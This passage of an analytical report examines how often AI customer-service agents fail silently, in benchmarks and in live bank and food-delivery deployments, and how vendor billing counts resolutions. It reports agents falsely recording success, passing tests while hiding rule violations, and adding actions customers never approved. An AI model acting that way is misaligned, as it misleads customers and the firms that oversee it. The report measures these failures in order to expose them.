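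Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with a recorded outcome. On easy tasks, agents that falsely recorded success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that reported failure. On the hardest tasks, the averages were 51 and 34. So agents that falsely recorded success seem to have stopped too soon on easy tasks, but did a lot of work on hard ones before making the false claim.

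These percentages apply only to agents that could report failure. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data because they recorded success every time they finished, whether or not they had done the task.

The falling share does not make hard tasks safer. The number of silent failures per task is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are silent, and the failure rate usually rises with difficulty. Suppose an agent fails 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and that AppWorld's shares apply:

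| Tasks | Failure rate (invented) | Silent share of failures | Silent failures per 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 10% | 88.2% | 8.8 |
| Hard | 50% | 70.1% | 35.1 |

The agent admits failure more often on the hard tasks but still misleads four times as many customers. Hard tasks produce more silent failures per task whenever the agent fails on them more than 1.26 times as often as on easy ones. The real difference is probably larger than that. Barres and colleagues found that the success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini fell close to zero on phone company tasks that needed more than seven actions.

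To find where silent failures are concentrated, a firm therefore needs both numbers for each kind of request. It could reasonably trust an agent's admission of failure on any task, but claims of success are false more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, so they deserve less trust there.

### Runs that passed but broke a rule

The false successes above all come from runs that were graded as failures, but Cao and colleagues looked at runs that passed. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and shop tasks of the original τ-bench, with four attempts at each task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer. They counted a pass as clean only if GPT-5, acting as grader, found nothing that made it a corrupt success.

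| Agent | Business | Passed | Passed cleanly | Corrupt share of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of passes contained at least one hidden violation. Excluding those passes can change which model looks best. In the shop tests, Mistral-Large-3 passed more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but Kimi-K2-Thinking had more passes without violations.

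These high figures warrant some caution. Minor violations count as much as serious ones, and GPT-5 graded its own conversations along with those of its competitors. People checked a random sample of 150 of its assessments and confirmed 89.3%, but this check and the airline review described earlier covered only violations that GPT-5 had reported, so they don't show how many it missed. A few cases came from the simulation itself, as when the customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no turn to act.

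Tests using other methods point in the same direction. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 (83%) of 58 τ²-bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a perfect grade. Some violations were fairly mild, such as not using a required tool, which risked a miscalculation. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a system that generates compliance tests and validates them with a logic solver. None of the six models tested on its 285 tasks reached very high compliance, and weaker models tended to change a record before looking anything up.

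The grade misses most of this because it depends on the final records. Cuadron and colleagues counted the extra and missing calls in each run relative to a correct solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changes a record cut the odds of passing by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup, which leaves the records unchanged, cut them by only 19%.

False successes and corrupt successes don't overlap, because only corrupt successes pass the test's grading. If the passes in Advani's corpus were corrupt as often as GPT-5's were, another 22% of those runs would contain a broken rule or a wrong statement. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates across different models and versions of the test, but it suggests that the 6.2% figure leaves out most of the problems a firm would want to know about.

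### How much does one success prove?

A firm may test a rare request once, see the agent handle it correctly and assume it always will. This is risky because the agent may fail the same request next time. The measure *pass^k* is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^1 is 90% and its pass^4 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

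Another agent might also have a pass^1 of 90% because it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. Its pass^4 is also 90%. This agent is much easier to manage, because a single test of each task shows which ones to give to operators. The first agent would pass a single test of any task nine times out of ten, so the result would be little help in predicting whether it will fail the next customer.

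Real agents fall in between. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 79% of single attempts in the shop and had a pass^4 of 58%. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, its pass^4 would have been about 39%, so its failures were partly concentrated on particular tasks. When corrupt successes counted as failures, its pass^4 dropped to 24% in the shop and 18% for the airline. The other two models scored 6% or lower on both.

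The newest tasks in this family are much harder. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page describes a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, which the agent has to search during the conversation. On average, a task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. Each request is ordinary by itself, but the two policies interact, so the agent has to do things in the right order.

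When Sierra released the bank tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 25.5% on a single attempt (pass^1) and 9.3% when it had to succeed on all four attempts (pass^4). GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. The bank results are undated, and newer models may have improved on them. On the older airline, shop and phone tasks, leading models routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt. Difficulty finding the right documents explains only part of this gap. Even when the researchers gave the agents the documents they needed, the best score at launch was about 40%.

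These scores include failures of every kind, even those the agent admits, so they don't show how many customers an agent would have misled. Some of the errors would be hard to notice. Sierra reports that many models carried out the expected actions correctly and then added one that the customer hadn't approved, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. A search for false claims would miss this kind of error, because the agent can describe everything it did truthfully and still leave the customer's account in the wrong state.

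### What the tests leave out

These rates don't estimate how many real tickets go wrong, because the tasks were not sampled from any firm's traffic. Barres and colleagues combined 15 groups of small faults, such as airplane mode being on, into 2,285 tasks for the phone company, then picked 114 with a balanced mix of problem types and lengths. This covers combinations of faults systematically, which a random sample of conversations may not do. But a firm whose customers mostly ask simple questions could see a much lower failure rate with the same agent.

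The records are also tidier than a real firm's. The phone company has four customers, nine lines and five plans. An agent there is unlikely to come across the out-of-date addresses or misleading empty search results that can cause silent failures in practice.

Simulated customers are a limited stand-in for real ones. Barres and colleagues gave some of the phone company's simulated customers one of two personalities, an office administrator who is comfortable with her phone or a retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Agents tended to do worse with the librarian. They did about as badly or worse with customers who had no personality description, so a simulated customer who seems neutral is not necessarily easy or typical. The researchers acknowledge that the test does not explicitly model the difference in knowledge between experts and novices.

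Earlier tests also leave out strong emotions. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tries to fill this gap with 580 tasks in eight kinds of business. Its developers reviewed every task by hand and had to correct 101 before use. More realistic tests will probably need similar checks to avoid marking correct agents as wrong, as earlier tests did.

The simulation also ends when the conversation does. A real customer who discovers days later that a refund never arrived may write again, perhaps angrily and with some details missing. An agent that handled the original request well could still mishandle this second conversation, and these tests would not show it.

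Requests that no written rule covers are the hardest to include in a benchmark. The grading program compares the result with a correct final state, so someone must first decide what the agent should have done. The late card whose owner has moved house could become a test task only after someone at the bank had noticed the combination and decided on the right answer. By then, the bank could also have added a rule for it to the agent's instructions.

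## How often do agents err in live customer service?

Live tickets don't come with correct answers to check against, so someone has to read real conversations to find out how often an agent is wrong. Stoianov and colleagues report such a review for the bank's referral agent. Their review is the main evidence in this section because they compared the agent with an older system on the same traffic and describe how the reviewers worked.

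### How the company ran the test

The older system was a scripted bot that recognized 29 kinds of request, sorted them into 20 scenarios and sent mostly prewritten answers. For eight days the company randomly assigned customers with referral questions to the bot or the agent, and each system got 45% of the traffic. The bot handled 17,552 conversations and the agent 17,745. The company randomized by customer, not by conversation, so someone who wrote twice got the same system both times. The agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the bot.

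The company then drew conversations at random from both groups, without looking for complaints or suspected errors, and mixed them together for its own quality assessors to read. The assessors had trained on the subject and passed an exam on examples with known answers. They saw the conversation and the customer's records, but not which system had replied or how an automated judge had scored the reply. Five assessors judged each item, and an error category counted only if at least three chose it.

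Assessors need access to the records because a false statement about a bonus deadline reads like a true one, and only someone who can look up the customer's application can tell them apart. Blinding matters too, since the assessors work for the company that wanted to launch the agent.

The three-of-five rule keeps one assessor's mistake from counting as an error, but it also discards real errors when the assessors can't agree on a category. They agreed on about 95% of items. In the sample of 722, where they found only five critical errors, the other 5% would be about 36 items. If five of those were also critical errors, the critical-error rate would double.

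Agreement among assessors also can't correct an error caused by a fault that all of them see. While calibrating their automated judge, the researchers audited human labels on 1,025 earlier answers. In 139 of them, reviewers had flagged an error because the annotation software had garbled a currency symbol that was correct in the original reply. In 109, reviewers had missed a real violation, such as an answer that left out required information. These labels came from a different exercise, in which three to five people reviewed each answer and one reviewer's flag was enough to count as an error. Human review is the best evidence available on live errors, but it produces both false alarms and missed errors.

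### What the assessors found

Assessors reviewed 747 interactions and found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of those handled by the agent and 25.9% of those handled by the bot. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Consultation errors include bad advice, pointless questions and ignoring an upset customer. In an earlier review of 674 answers, assessors found agents confusing the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, and failing to say when a bonus would arrive.

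The breakdown by type of error is more informative than the total:

| Error | Scripted bot | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action unrelated to the customer's need | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| Question unrelated to the customer's need | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Advice unrelated to the customer's need | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Failure to address negative sentiment | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| At least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the first row. The third row is more worrying for silent failures, because customers can usually tell that something has gone wrong when they get an irrelevant question but may not notice when they get plausible advice meant for a different situation. The agent gave such advice slightly more often than the bot, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). About 70% of the agent's faulty interactions included this error. The agent made far fewer errors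 overall, but the test provides no evidence that it misadvised fewer customers.

Critical errors are much rarer, at 0.7% of the 722 segments. In an earlier nine-day trial, assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each of three trained versions of the agent. The version the company later chose had a similar critical-error rate of 0.9% (95% interval 0.4% to 1.8%), while the other two had rates of 3.1% and 2.8%. The version with the 3.1% rate made critical errors more than three times as often as the chosen one, yet it closed a similar share of its conversations (82.2%, compared with 84.4%). Assessors also found that it made factual claims its sources didn't support in 5.0% of its answers, compared with 0.6% for the chosen version.

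Replacing the old bot clearly reduced errors overall. The paper gives no critical-error rate for the old bot, so it is unknown whether critical errors also fell.

### What a rate of 0.7% means at scale

The 95% interval around the 0.7% critical-error rate is 0.3% to 1.6%, or about 300 to 1,600 critical errors per 100,000 segments. During the test, the bank's customers started roughly 4,900 referral conversations a day, so 100,000 conversations would take about three weeks. The company's acceptance threshold was a critical-error rate below 5%, which would have allowed almost 5,000 critical errors per 100,000 segments.

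The low rate also depends on the agent being limited to looking things up. It can misinform a customer about a bonus, but it cannot pay one to the wrong person. The false successes in the simulated airline and shop came mostly from agents that could change bookings and orders. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish how reliable such an agent would be, so a firm whose agent issues refunds should not assume the 0.7% figure applies.

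### Did the agent get worse after launch?

Assessors kept reviewing conversations after the company launched the agent. On 19 of the first 25 days, they recorded consultation errors in 1,644 of 13,615 reviewed consultations, or 12.07%. This looks like a decline in quality compared with the 9.3% from the test, and a much more serious one compared with the 0.7%.

Comparing 12.07% with 0.7% is a mistake, because the 0.7% counts only critical errors and the 12.07% counts errors of any severity. Comparing it with 9.3% is more reasonable but still weak. The published percentages are consistent with 38 faulty interactions out of 407 for the agent, which gives a 95% interval of about 6.9% to 12.6%. The later rate of 12.07% falls inside that interval, so chance in the smaller sample could account for the whole difference.

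The researchers also warn that the mix of requests and how conversations were chosen for review may have changed between the two periods. The agent also closed more conversations after launch than in the test, and some of the additional ones may have been harder. The decline may be real, but these data aren't enough to establish it. To find out, the company would have to review random samples from both periods under the same protocol, preferably comparing the same kinds of request.

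### How many of these errors were silent?

The review doesn't directly measure how often agents fail silently. The assessors sampled all conversations, including those the agent handed over to an operator, and errors in those conversations aren't silent. They also counted a consultation error when an agent answered correctly but ignored the customer's irritation, even though it had met her need.

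Firms need to know how often the conversations an agent closes contain an error, but the paper doesn't report this rate separately. If each reviewed interaction counts as one conversation, the published figures put the rate between zero and 11.5%. It would be zero if every faulty conversation was among the 19.2% that went to an operator, and 11.5% if every one was among the 80.8% that the agent closed. The true rate is probably well above zero, because bad advice is the agent's most common error and a customer who believes it has no reason to ask for an operator.

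Assessors can also find errors only in the conversations they read. After launch, they read about 720 conversations on each day with results. If daily traffic was still about 4,900 conversations, that was roughly one in seven. At an error rate of 12%, the unread conversations would have contained about 500 errors a day, most of them presumably minor.

### Meituan's error rates come from simulations

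Jiang and colleagues tested their food-delivery agent on a fixed set of 559 simulated cases, in which a language model plays the customer and a program keeps track of orders and refunds. They report that five updates reduced the agent's rate of confirmed "bad cases" from 6.42% to 1.97%. The agent it was built to replace, which runs on GPT-5.4, had a rate of 4.60%. Both agents serve real customers in seven regions, but these figures don't measure their error rates in live service.

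A separate language model, not a person, judged the conversations, and only confirmed failures counted. Conversations it did not examine closely or could not classify stayed in the total but did not count as failures. The researchers therefore describe the rate as a conservative lower bound.

The 1.97% rate is 11 conversations, with an interval of about 1.1% to 3.5%. The initial 6.42% is about 36 conversations, so the improvement within the test is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Neither 6.42% nor 4.60% gives a whole number of cases out of 559, so the totals probably varied slightly. Most of the fall came with the first and fifth updates. The rate was 4.35% after the first, stayed between 4.1% and 4.8% for the next three, and dropped by half with the fifth. For the fifth update, the company tried four training variants on the same test. They had between 10 and 16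 bad cases, and the researchers caution against reading anything into a difference of a few cases.

A second measure from the same test ranked the two agents the other way round. It checks whether the agent took the required steps, avoided forbidden ones and left the order in the right state. Meituan's final agent failed this check in 5.9% of cases, and the GPT-5.4 agent failed it in 3.2%. An agent can also lower its bad-case rate by doing less. The version that learned to send every customer straight to an operator had a bad-case rate of 1.88%, lower than the deployed version's, because it made few decisions that could go wrong.

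Meituan also inspects live conversations around the clock and trains on the confirmed failures, but the paper doesn't report an error rate for these conversations. The researchers use the live rate for monitoring because the traffic keeps changing. Their published live comparison uses customer ratings. Meituan's agent began with a share of four- and five-star ratings 4.6 percentage points below the GPT-5.4 agent's. After the last update, its share was 1.7 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.47).

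### Do operators make fewer mistakes?

Whether 9.3% is a high error rate depends partly on how often operators would have erred on the same tickets, which none of the three companies reports. The referral agent's assessors read conversations from the bot and the agent, but none from operators. Including those would have been the obvious way to get a comparable figure.

The only estimate of operator errors in these papers is at most about 5%, from the manual review of operators' replies. That figure covers only incorrect statements, while the agent's 9.3% also includes irrelevant questions and a poor response to frustration, so we can't conclude that operators are twice as accurate as the agent. The 5% also comes from small batches that the researchers inspected to test their fact-checking software.

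While training the agent, Stoianov and colleagues turned the assessors' comments on those 674 earlier answers into 14 yes-or-no checks for recurring errors. Ten of the checks flagged a trained version of the agent in more than 5% of dialogues, and significantly more often than they flagged operators' replies. The agent's worse result is unsurprising, because the checks came from the agents' own mistakes and would miss errors that only operators make. The researchers then trained the agent to avoid these errors, but they don't report a new comparison with operators.

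Nubank compares its agents with expert operators in live service, but by customer rating. Gupta and colleagues use a transactional net promoter score, which comes from asking customers right after the contact how likely they are to recommend the service. All five of the bank's agents scored below the operators:

| Nubank agent | Points below expert operators |
| --- | --- |
| Card management | 1.1 |
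| Product explanation | 6.2 |
| Credit limits | 7.1 |
| Card delivery | 10 |
| Debt management | 23.6 |

The agents transfer customers they cannot help to operators, who probably get harder cases and more frustrated people. The operators' lead might therefore be larger on identical tickets than the table suggests. But a rating also reflects patience, speed and whether the customer liked the answer. Someone who is refused a higher credit limit may give a correct reply a low score. The gaps give reason to suspect that operators still do better, especially with debt, but they don't show how often the agents err.

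### What do these averages say about rare requests?

None of these three papers reports error rates for rare request types, so we can't tell from their averages how often agents err on edge cases. Stoianov and colleagues divide errors by kind, such as bad advice or an irrelevant question. Gupta and colleagues report results by broad topic, such as card delivery, which is among the bank's most common. Jiang and colleagues report live satisfaction by scenario. Their agent scored 5.9 points higher than the GPT-5.4 agent on food quality and 3.3 points lower on refunds and compensation. These are satisfaction ratings rather than error rates, they cover ordinary complaints, and the researchers consider them only indicative because the counts are small.

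An agent can have a low average error rate and still fail often on rare requests. If a request type made up less than 0.7% of the referral agent's segments, the agent could make a critical error in every one of them without exceeding the 0.7% average that the assessors found.

One uncommon request, the search for an unlinked application, came up in 2.0% of the referral agent's conversations. A random sample of 722 segments would include about 14 of these. Even if the researchers had reported errors in them separately, 14 cases would be too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the agent had handled all of them correctly, its true error rate on such requests could still be as high as about 20%.

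Meituan's simulated test comes closer to measuring edge cases in one respect. Its designers built it from the decision points in the company's written procedures, such as whether a parcel that the customer reports missing is recorded as delivered or still on its way. A rare branch of a procedure can therefore count as much as a common one. But the paper reports only the average over the whole test, and the test doesn't cover requests that the procedures don't mention.

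The error rates in the table below all come from the companies that built or run the agents. Intervals marked with an asterisk are unpublished and were calculated from the counts using Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages. The calculation treats each sample as random.

| Deployment | Population | What counted | Who judged | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
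| Referral agent, live test | About 407 interactions | Any consultation error | Five blinded assessors, three must agree | 9.3% | 6.9–12.6%* |
| Scripted bot, same test | About 340 interactions | Any consultation error | Same | 25.9% | 21.5–30.8%* |
| Referral agent, live test | 722 segments | Critical error | Same | 0.7% | 0.3–1.6% |
| Referral agent, earlier live trial | 800 conversations | Critical error | Same | 0.9% | 0.4–1.8% |
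| Referral agent, after launch | 13,615 consultations | Any consultation error | Company assessors | 12.07% | 11.5–12.6%* |
| Bank's operators | Replies inspected during development | Incorrect statement | Researchers | At most about 5% | None |
| Meituan agent, before updates | 559 simulated cases | Confirmed bad case | Language model | 6.42% | 4.7–8.8%* |
| Meituan agent, after five updates | 559 simulated cases | Confirmed bad case | Language model | 1.97% | 1.1–3.5%* |
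| GPT-5.4 agent at Meituan | 559 simulated cases | Confirmed bad case | Language model | 4.60% | 3.2–6.7%* |

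## Why do firms miss these failures?

Firms mostly monitor their agents through a few numbers on a dashboard, and the closure rate is usually the most prominent. A silent failure raises the closure rate just as a correct answer does. The companies that sell agents also count many of these closures as resolutions, often only because the customer stopped writing.

### When the customer simply leaves

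Intercom, a software company, sells an agent called Fin. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks", or leaves after the answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges firms that use Fin $0.99 for either kind. It acknowledges that these firms also pay when a customer finds the answer useless and gives up, unless Fin detected her frustration and passed her to an operator.

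Intercom does correct some of these counts. If the customer comes back to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, the company takes the resolution off the bill. It also charges nothing if Fin's last message was a clarifying question the customer never answered. Its rule for transfers to a person is harder to defend. A firm can have Fin collect details first, and if a customer asks for a person, gets a request for details and then goes quiet, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. When a firm runs Fin on another company's help-desk software, Fin counts a conversation as unresolved once the customer has asked for a person, and as resolved after 24 hours of silence.

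Zendesk, another large vendor, checks more before it charges. It waits 72 hours, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent resolved the request. Zendesk bills for the conversation if the model classifies it as resolved (a "verified resolution") and doesn't charge otherwise (a "contained resolution").

Zendesk's reporting, however, has become looser. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that since May 18 the automated resolution rate on the dashboard has included contained resolutions as well as verified ones. Suppose that the agent closes 600 of 1,000 conversations and Zendesk's model verifies 450 of them. The old formula gives a rate of 45%, and the new one gives 60% because it adds the 150 unverified conversations. The dashboard lists the two kinds separately, so a manager can tell them apart if she checks. But Zendesk is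 also relabeling up to two years of past conversations, so the chart may show no jump in May to alert her to the change.

Some accounts still have the older pricing model, according to Zendesk's *Documentation resources for understanding automated resolution usage*. Under that model, Zendesk counted certain automatic replies as resolutions if nobody answered them for 72 hours, without checking their content. The company said it would stop charging for these replies as part of the May change.

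When Salesforce launched its Agentforce Help Agent, it promised that a firm pays nothing if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy". Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* describes a less generous billing rule, based on an interview with Prasad Raje, a senior vice president at Salesforce. A session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the customer's last feedback is not explicitly negative, and she either does not go to an operator or ends with explicitly positive feedback. If she says nothing for two hours in a chat, or ten minutes on the phone, Salesforce bills $2. So the firm pays for a customer who walks away unhappy unless she says so first. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility" into why customers leave.

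Sierra and Decagon, two newer vendors, also offer outcome-based pricing. According to Sacra's *Outcome-based support pricing threatens Intercom*, Decagon charges either per conversation or only when its agent fully resolves an issue without a handoff, and Sierra similarly ties its price to outcomes. Neither description covers customers who leave without saying anything, so a buyer would want the contract to specify how those conversations are billed.

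| Vendor | Silence before it counts | Other conditions | Does the firm pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercom (Fin) | 24 hours on other companies' help desks | Fin gave an answer | Yes, $0.99 |
| Zendesk | 72 hours | A language model reads the conversation | Only if the model finds the request resolved |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by phone | Enough turns and no explicit complaint | Yes, $2 |

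These rules would probably all miss the replacement card on its way to an old address. The customer believes the agent and thanks it, so Intercom counts the conversation as a *confirmed* resolution. Zendesk's model reads what she and the agent wrote, but not the bank's database, which holds the address on the order. The waiting periods would normally end before the card was due. Intercom would remove its charge if she later returned to the same conversation, but she might well start a new one or phone the bank.

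A firm can catch a mistake and still have it recorded as a success. In the 2025 forum post *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, an Intercom customer, bosbeest, complained that when staff corrected a wrong answer before the person asking could request a human, Intercom billed the conversation as an assumed resolution. Under Intercom's current rules, a conversation still stays resolved when an employee joins it, provided Fin has answered and the person has not asked for more help. In another forum post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom customer reviewed four weeks of tickets. The software marked 16 of the 40 tickets involving Fin as resolved by Fin, but the customer judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. By that count, Fin resolved 17.5% of the tickets, while the dashboard showed 40%. Forum complaints show that this happens, but not how often.

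Intercom reports assumed and confirmed resolution rates separately, so a firm can discount the assumed ones. This helps with customers who gave up, but not with those who believed a wrong answer.

### What the satisfaction survey registered

In the trial of the bank's referral agent, assessors found errors in 9.3% of the agent's interactions and 25.9% of the old bot's. One might expect the agent's customers to have been happier. Stoianov and colleagues found no sign of this in the ratings:

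| Measure | Scripted bot | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean CSAT | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey response rate | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

The ratings were slightly worse for the agent, but neither the mean nor the share of negative ratings differed significantly.

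Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because enough customers replied for a large improvement among those who answer surveys to show up. If the response rates apply to all conversations, there were about 1,560 ratings for the agent and 1,770 for the bot. By a rough calculation, that puts the true change in negative ratings between a fall of one percentage point and a rise of four.

About nine in ten customers gave no rating, and those who did may not be typical. If people answer mainly when they are very pleased or very annoyed, for example, the survey would miss a change in how the rest were treated. The response rate also differed between the two systems, so the two groups of raters may not be comparable.

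A second explanation is that the survey measures how satisfied customers are with an answer, not whether it is accurate. People who ask about a referral bonus often hope to get one. A customer may give a low rating if the agent correctly tells her that she doesn't qualify, and a high one if it invents a payment date, because she can't check the date until after the survey is over.

Operators may also have raised the bot's score. They took over 36.7% of the bot's conversations but only 19.2% of the agent's. If customers rated the whole conversation, many of the bot's ratings partly reflected an operator's work. The researchers don't report ratings separately for conversations that operators finished, so this is a guess. Assessors could help by reviewing a sample of rated conversations and comparing the scores that customers gave to right and wrong answers.

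Whatever the explanation, an average rating is a poor way to detect failures on rare requests. Suppose one kind of request makes up 2% of the rated conversations, the agent gets them all wrong, and every affected customer notices at once and gives one star out of five instead of the usual 4.4. The mean then falls by about 0.07, roughly the difference this trial could not distinguish from chance. In practice, many of those customers wouldn't notice before rating the conversation, so the mean would fall by less.

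After launch, the weekly average score stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 for four weeks. A manager could easily find that steadiness reassuring, but over much the same period assessors found errors in about 12% of the consultations they reviewed. The average was also well below the 4.38 from the trial, which may be because the traffic changed or because the company averaged the scores differently.

### What repeat contact catches

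Repeat contact was lower, as expected. Within 48 hours, 28.9% of the agent's customers came back, compared with 34.1% of the bot's. Unlike the survey, this measure covers customers who would never fill in a form. But it detects a wrong answer only if the customer discovers the error within that time and still thinks it is worth writing again.

Counting repeat contacts misses customers who haven't discovered the error, who have given up, or who contact the firm again through a channel that its software doesn't link to the first conversation. It also misses every failure in the customer's favor, such as a refund that policy doesn't allow.

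The size of the agent's advantage depends on the period over which repeat contacts are counted. It was 3.7 percentage points after one day, 5.2 after two and only 2.9 after five. Between the second and the fifth day, another 10.9% of the agent's conversations led to a repeat contact, compared with 8.6% of the bot's. This difference could be the delayed effect of wrong answers that customers had believed or, equally, of correct ones, and the totals can't distinguish between the two. For example, a customer who is correctly told that an update can take four days has good reason to write again on the fifth if nothing has changed.

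Most repeat contacts probably have nothing to do with errors. Even if every consultation error by the agent had brought the customer back within 48 hours, errors would account for only about a third of repeat contacts (an error rate of 9.3% against a repeat-contact rate of 28.9%). The rest would be new questions, reminders and requests for a different answer. In the eight days of the trial, the agent's conversations were followed by about 5,100 repeat contacts within 48 hours. A firm using these contacts to find failures would have to work out which ones came from errors.

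### Scores depend on which cases the agent keeps

Gupta and colleagues note that a firm can usually raise customer satisfaction by accepting a lower self-service rate. For example, it can send difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to operators and leave the agent only the easier cases. They describe this as a general trade-off and do not measure it at Nubank.

Suppose an agent has 800 easy conversations, in which 80% of customers are satisfied, and 200 hard ones, in which 40% are. Its overall score is 72%. If it hands all the hard ones to human operators, its score rises to 80%, even though its answers are no better. The operators' score may fall because they now get the hard cases, which would make the agent look even better by comparison.

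The referral trial gives slight evidence of this shift. Operators spent an average of 110 seconds per conversation with the bot and 72 seconds with the agent. If these averages include conversations that no operator touched, the time per conversation that operators actually handled rose from about 5.0 minutes to 6.3. The agent may have taken over the quick cases and left operators the slow ones, but operators might also have needed the extra time to read what the agent had written.

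Silent failures depend on how the agent decides which cases are hard. An unusual request that looks ordinary may not trigger Nubank's handoff conditions, such as low confidence, so the agent keeps it and may get it wrong. Handing off the hard cases that the agent does recognize raises the average score, so the firm has less reason to look for the ones that remain.

### Who gets paid for a wrong answer?

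Charging per resolution gives vendors a reason to count doubtful cases as resolved. Suppose an agent closes 800 conversations in a week, 40 of them wrongly. At $0.99 per resolution, the vendor collects $39.60 for the wrong closures if none of those 40 customers returns to the same conversation. If the agent had handed them to operators instead, the vendor would normally have collected nothing. The sum is small, but the vendor earns more from the worse outcome. Intercom now also charges $0.99 for a handoff that a client firm has written into one of Fin's procedures, which removes the difference for those handoffs.

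Intercom, which reports an average resolution rate of 67%, argues that this form of payment aligned its interests with its customers' because its revenue depended on Fin's performance. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* likewise concludes that paying for verified resolutions aligns Zendesk's commercial model with business outcomes. This is true to the extent that the resolutions counted are real. In CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, the consultant Bill Staikos asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up or leaves unhappy. A commentary on the same product, *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, warns that when money is attached to a measure, people treat it as a target and game it.

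Vendors can reasonably reply that a firm will drop an agent that misleads its customers. They therefore have a strong interest in avoiding failures that the firm can see, such as rude replies, endless loops and mistakes that customers complain about, but much less interest in preventing mistakes that neither the firm nor the customer notices. The people who complained on Intercom's forum were reading the conversations themselves, and a firm that relies on the dashboard will see fewer of these problems. None of this shows that any vendor has deliberately made its agent slower to hand over to a person, and Intercom advises firms that worry about frustrated customers to set up rules for earlier escalation.

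Some vendors also assess the work they charge for. Zendesk uses its own language model to decide whether a conversation was resolved and can be billed. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar arrangement, in which the system's own model is used to assess whether the agent resolved the conversation. These models can mistakenly count failures as resolutions, and vendors lose revenue if they correct those errors. Evaluating the conversation is still a better test than assuming that a customer who stops replying has been helped. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* accuses many platforms of logging a resolution after a short period whether or not the customer got what they needed. Zendesk is a competitor, but its claim is consistent with Intercom's and Salesforce's published rules.

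Disputing a charge may not settle whether the agent's answer was right either. Raje told Martin that in a dispute Salesforce can supply session counts and full transcripts to verify that it applied its rules correctly. The transcripts would show whether the customer asked for a person or left negative feedback, but somebody would have to compare the agent's answer with the firm's own rules and records to find out whether it was accurate.

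### Reviews built around operators

Support teams designed their quality checks for human operators, before AI agents arrived. This can leave a gap even at a company that reviews carefully, as the referral agent's development shows. Its main offline test and the 674 answers that assessors commented on both came from conversations that the old bot had failed to close and an operator had handled. To find missing rules, the researchers compared operators' replies with the agent's knowledge base.

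All three methods depend on an operator getting involved, so they can't show what went wrong in conversations that the bot closed by itself. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that the offline test doesn't represent all traffic or directly measure whether customers got their problems solved. To compensate, they had assessors read random samples of live conversations. A company that skipped that step would learn mainly from the tickets its automation had already failed to close.

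The gap also grows as the agent improves. After launch, roughly 15% of referral conversations reached an operator. If the agent confidently gives a wrong answer to an unusual question and closes the ticket, no operator writes the correct reply that would expose the missing rule. As the agent closes more such tickets, the firm has fewer correct replies to compare with the agent's documents.

Random samples of live conversations avoid this bias, but they are small. The assessors' comparison in the main trial covered about 2% of its 35,297 conversations, enough to show that the agent erred less often than the bot but not enough to show much about rare requests. The company read far more after launch. We know much less about how many closed tickets other firms read.

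Checking only a small sample can be reasonable, because reading every conversation could cost more than the errors do. In the referral trial, the agent saved about 37 seconds of operator time per conversation compared with the bot, so one person who spent longer than that reading each conversation would use up all the time saved. Looking up the customer's records would take longer still, and the company had five assessors judge each item in its trial.

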